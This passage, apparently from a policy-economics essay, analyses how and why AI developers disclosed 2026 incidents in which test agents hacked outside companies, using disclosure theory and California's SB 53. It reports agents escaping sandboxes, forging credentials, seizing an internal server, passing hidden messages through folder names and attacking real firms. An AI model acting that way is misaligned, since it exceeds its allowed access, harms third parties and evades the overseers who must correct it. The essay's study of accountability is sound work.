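That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins within two days. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. The search missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of the fourth break-in to 9 September.

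Meta confirmed its incident after the news site The Information learned of it from unnamed sources (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Two days after Meta's statement, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask when Meta had detected the break-in, when it had told the victim and whether it had told any federal agency.

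Google confirmed its break-ins after a report in the Wall Street Journal. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google said it had notified the authorities and made sure that the three companies knew, but gives no date for either.

Less is public about the Medicare case. On 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event, OpenAI told the Australian government about a June breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. By 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer was describing the extra monitoring it had introduced since then, in a report from the Australian parliament quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such incidents. The dates of the breach and the disclosure don't show whether OpenAI found the breach in June and kept quiet all summer, or found it in September while searching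 old records and reported it quickly.

### When a developer knows

When OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack depends on whose knowledge within the company counts. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents going online without permission and leaving each other messages. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal server, and the staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day.

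All of this happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI couldn't have known about the attack yet. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

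A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like SB 53's, therefore depends on how well a company shares information internally and how hard it looks for incidents. Anthropic had records of its January break-in for about seven months before anyone noticed it, and would presumably have taken longer if OpenAI's announcement had not prompted a search.

### Silence that nobody can interpret

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why firms can withhold bad news even when investors are fully rational. The unravelling argument assumes investors know that every firm has information, and Dye dropped that assumption. A manager who has received no information can't prove it, so investors can't tell whether a silent firm is withholding bad news or has nothing to disclose.

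Suppose that investors think there is a chance q that a firm has information, and that the value it would reveal is spread evenly between the worst and best cases. The share of informed firms that stay silent is then

√(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If investors think only 10% of firms have information, 49% of those that do will stay silent. That share falls to 41% if investors think 50% of firms have information, as in the earlier example of firms with untested products. It falls to 24% if they think 90% do, and to 9% if they think 99% do. In this model, firms with information stay silent only to keep investors from finding out how bad the news is, not to protect trade secrets.

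Break-ins by AI agents fit this theory well. A developer that has had no break-ins cannot prove it, and a developer that has had one can wrongly believe it has had none, as Anthropic's January case shows. Before July 2026 few customers would have thought to ask, so q was close to zero. OpenAI's announcement raised q for every company that ran similar tests.

Outsiders can be far from assuming the worst when a company stays silent. Google had known about its own break-ins since late July but had not disclosed them by 6 August, when Willison listed the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and joked that Google needed to catch up on accidentally attacking other companies. Willison, who followed these incidents more closely than almost any customer, had taken Google's silence to mean that it had none.

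### Cyber-attacks on listed companies

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) tested Dye's idea on hacked companies. Managers have reason to hide an attack, and investors can rarely discover one on their own. The researchers compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld but outsiders later revealed.

| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then revealed by outsiders |
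|---|---|---|
| Fall in share value in the month of the news | About 0.7% | About 3.6% |
| For a company worth $10 billion | $70 million | $360 million |

They interpret the difference as a sign that managers admit the milder attacks and hide the severe ones. Dye's model predicts this, since in it the firms with the worst news stay silent. But investors may also be punishing the concealment itself. If so, part of the larger fall belongs in S, the term in the compliance condition for what a firm loses if someone discovers that it hid something. The study also can't include attacks that nobody revealed, so it can't show how many there were.

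Amir and colleagues estimated from the two market reactions that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. An admission lowers the share price less when investors suspect an attack, because the price already reflects some of the loss. If an attack reduces a company's value by $300 million and investors think it is 5% likely, they have already taken off $15 million, and an admission takes off another $285 million. At 40%, they have taken off $120 million, and an admission takes off another $180 million.

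### Comparing the AI cases

By the study's definition, Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, while Meta and Google withheld theirs until the press found out. That label may be unfair to Meta, which had known about its incident for perhaps a week or two and could have been preparing a statement. The Hugging Face attack fits neither category, because OpenAI didn't know that its models were responsible when the victim announced it.

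The severity of the incidents doesn't fit the pattern. Anthropic volunteered fairly serious ones: one model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and another model's malware ran on 15 outside systems. The case that stayed secret longest was apparently milder. Google said its model caused no harm and stopped each time it realised it was in a real company's systems. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company therefore thought the incidents did not require public disclosure. But the public has only Google's word for how mild they were, and the study gives reason to be sceptical of a firm's account of something it had withheld.

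Six cases from four companies are too few to confirm or refute the study, and they differ from the cases it covers. A hacked company can often keep the attack to itself, but when a developer's model hacks somebody else, the victim may find out and go public. That should make disclosure more common. Share prices also put less pressure on these developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still private that summer and Meta and Alphabet are so large.

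The most useful comparison is between the four developers that had used Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said their break-ins were all part of the same issue and that it had told them in late July. They therefore had similar news at about the same time. Anthropic published on 30 July and named Irregular. OpenAI disclosed its incident with the vendor on 5 August, the same day Meta confirmed its own. Google waited until 18 September.

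After Anthropic's post, anyone who knew that Irregular also tested Google's models had good reason to be suspicious. Google still said nothing in public for another 50 days, until the press report prompted it to speak. If its managers had a threshold like the one Amir and colleagues estimate, either outsiders' suspicion never reached it or Google didn't think outsiders' opinions mattered much.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran tests from 25 to 28 July in which agents targeted real people and organisations, without success. It had published a report by 5 August. The institute has no AI product to sell, so it had less to lose by publishing than a developer would. But its report shows that an organisation can investigate and publish in about a week, roughly as long as Anthropic took.

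Outsiders continued to find cases that no developer had announced. In September three researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites, including Wikipedia, and in October reported activity by OpenAI's agents that also seems to have begun in May. OpenAI may not have known about all of this. The table includes only the six disclosures that became public in a form that allows comparison, and their share of all break-ins is unknown.

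### Why SB 53 did not apply

California told reporters that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack does not clearly fit any of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What the act counts | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured | Nobody stole the models, and nobody was hurt |
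| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but there is no sign of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

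Only the last part is open to dispute. The agents forged credentials to gain control of an internal server. They didn't hide anything in particular from staff, but they passed messages through folder names, where nobody was looking for them. A prosecutor could call that deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited faulty software and didn't mislead anyone. The exception for tests might not protect OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure whether models could hack a practice target, not whether they would escape from the company's own systems. The state would also have to show that the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's statement that the attack was an "unprecedented cyber incident" would help the state show this, but evidently the state didn't think the case met the legal test.

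The same reasoning excludes the other, smaller break-ins. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it had been a mistake to pass the narrower law instead of his original bill. The gap may extend beyond California. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach.

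A wider definition would have made only a limited difference. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed their July cases well within SB 53's 15 days, and Meta probably did too. Google would have had to report in August, and so would OpenAI on the Medicare case, if it had known about it by then. But those reports would have been confidential, so customers would still have had to wait for the Wall Street Journal's story. The main benefit would have been to let an official who saw one developer's report about Irregular ask the vendor's other clients whether they had the same problem.

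### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models still in training or under evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wanted the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise the outsider's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The quoted passage would require developers to look for incidents but not to report them. Unless legislators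 also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another attack like the one on Hugging Face and still have no duty to tell the state.

A monitoring rule would still address a weakness, since OpenAI and Anthropic both missed signs in their cases. It would also make ignorance a poor excuse. In Dye's terms, if everyone knows that developers must monitor, q rises and silence becomes more suspicious.

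The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and lawmakers do not appear to have acted on it in time. State agencies were still recommending a wider definition of reportable incidents in mid-November, which suggests the legislature had not adopted one.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to ask for a disclosure duty. The public already knew about its worst incident, so the duty would harm it less than it would harm a rival with an undisclosed one. It had also begun to monitor its models more closely, and a legal requirement would make competitors pay for the same work. These motives don't make the proposal a bad one. If a company has already been hurt by disclosure and wants its rivals to be held to the same rule, legislators can use its support.

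### Why the developers disclosed

The easiest explanation for OpenAI's announcement is that Hugging Face would probably have exposed the company anyway. When the two companies spoke on 20 July, Hugging Face said that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Outside experts and the police were also involved, so the chance of discovery, p, was close to one, and even a company that cared only about money would have disclosed. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had selfish motives, because it reached out before it heard about the server name, and a responsible company would have done the same.

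OpenAI's later disclosures are more informative, because no victim could have forced it to describe the alarms it ignored in May and June. But it did face other pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings.

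Anthropic's case provides the best evidence of a sense of responsibility. It looked for break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, told them, and published within a week of finding the incidents. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. In September, after further analysis, it withdrew this flattering explanation. It said that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, and that the company should not have made such strong claims.

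But Anthropic was also responding to OpenAI, as it says itself, and its July post lists several ways in which its own incidents looked better than OpenAI's. A company that discloses second can make that comparison, and it has less to lose because customers have already begun to worry about every developer. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models generally. Once Anthropic had told the victims and Irregular, it also had to assume that the story might leak. It could have avoided that risk by not searching for incidents, so rivalry and fear of exposure explain the timing of its post better than they explain its decision to search.

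A more cynical reading is that the disclosures were advertisements, since a model that can break into a well-defended company must be powerful. OpenAI (2026) gives this some support. In its first statement, the company mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and a pre-release model more capable than the one it was selling, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist who made the similar point that OpenAI could call its unreleased models frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

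Advertising is a weak explanation for why OpenAI disclosed the attack at all. A developer can advertise the same ability with a test score, without admitting that it lost control of its models. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and California later sued it over the attack. Advertising explains the other developers' disclosures poorly too. Anthropic stressed that its models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Google emphasised that its model had stopped. Meta gave few details, and NPR (2026) pointed out that Meta's statement came on the day it launched a new coding agent. The launch made it a bad day to announce a hack, though the press seems to have chosen the timing. Advertising probably influenced how OpenAI described the attack more than its decision to disclose it.

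### Telling the motives apart

Dates from developers' internal records would help most in explaining why they disclosed. If a developer drafted its announcement before a journalist called or a victim complained, fear of being exposed by that journalist or victim can't be the whole explanation. Blunt Rochester asked Meta for a time-stamped account and for an explanation of any earlier incident it had not disclosed. California's lawsuit may also bring OpenAI's internal messages into court.

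The best test of a developer's responsibility is whether it discloses incidents that outsiders could hardly have discovered. A developer that fears only exposure will disclose break-ins that a victim is likely to notice and keep quiet about those that happen entirely on its own servers. OpenAI's report describes agents attacking the company's own infrastructure, with no outside victim. This is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't motivated only by fear of exposure, although it had to write the report anyway.

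If developers disclose attacks mostly as advertising, they are likely to announce impressive ones and hide clumsy ones, such as a model guessing a password. If they are mostly reacting to rivals, disclosures are likely to cluster after a rival's announcement and stop when public attention moves on. The July and August cases did cluster, but one vendor's error connects most of them, so they would have clustered even if developers were not reacting to rivals.

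All of these tests need a list of incidents that doesn't come from the developers' announcements. An inspector could compare a random sample of a developer's test records with what the company had disclosed. Anthropic has agreed to a similar check, in which METR will get access to records from outside the periods when Anthropic's incidents occurred. METR could then find out whether Anthropic missed or left out anything in the records METR examines. Only a similar check at Google, Meta and OpenAI would show whether the companies that disclosed less had less to disclose.
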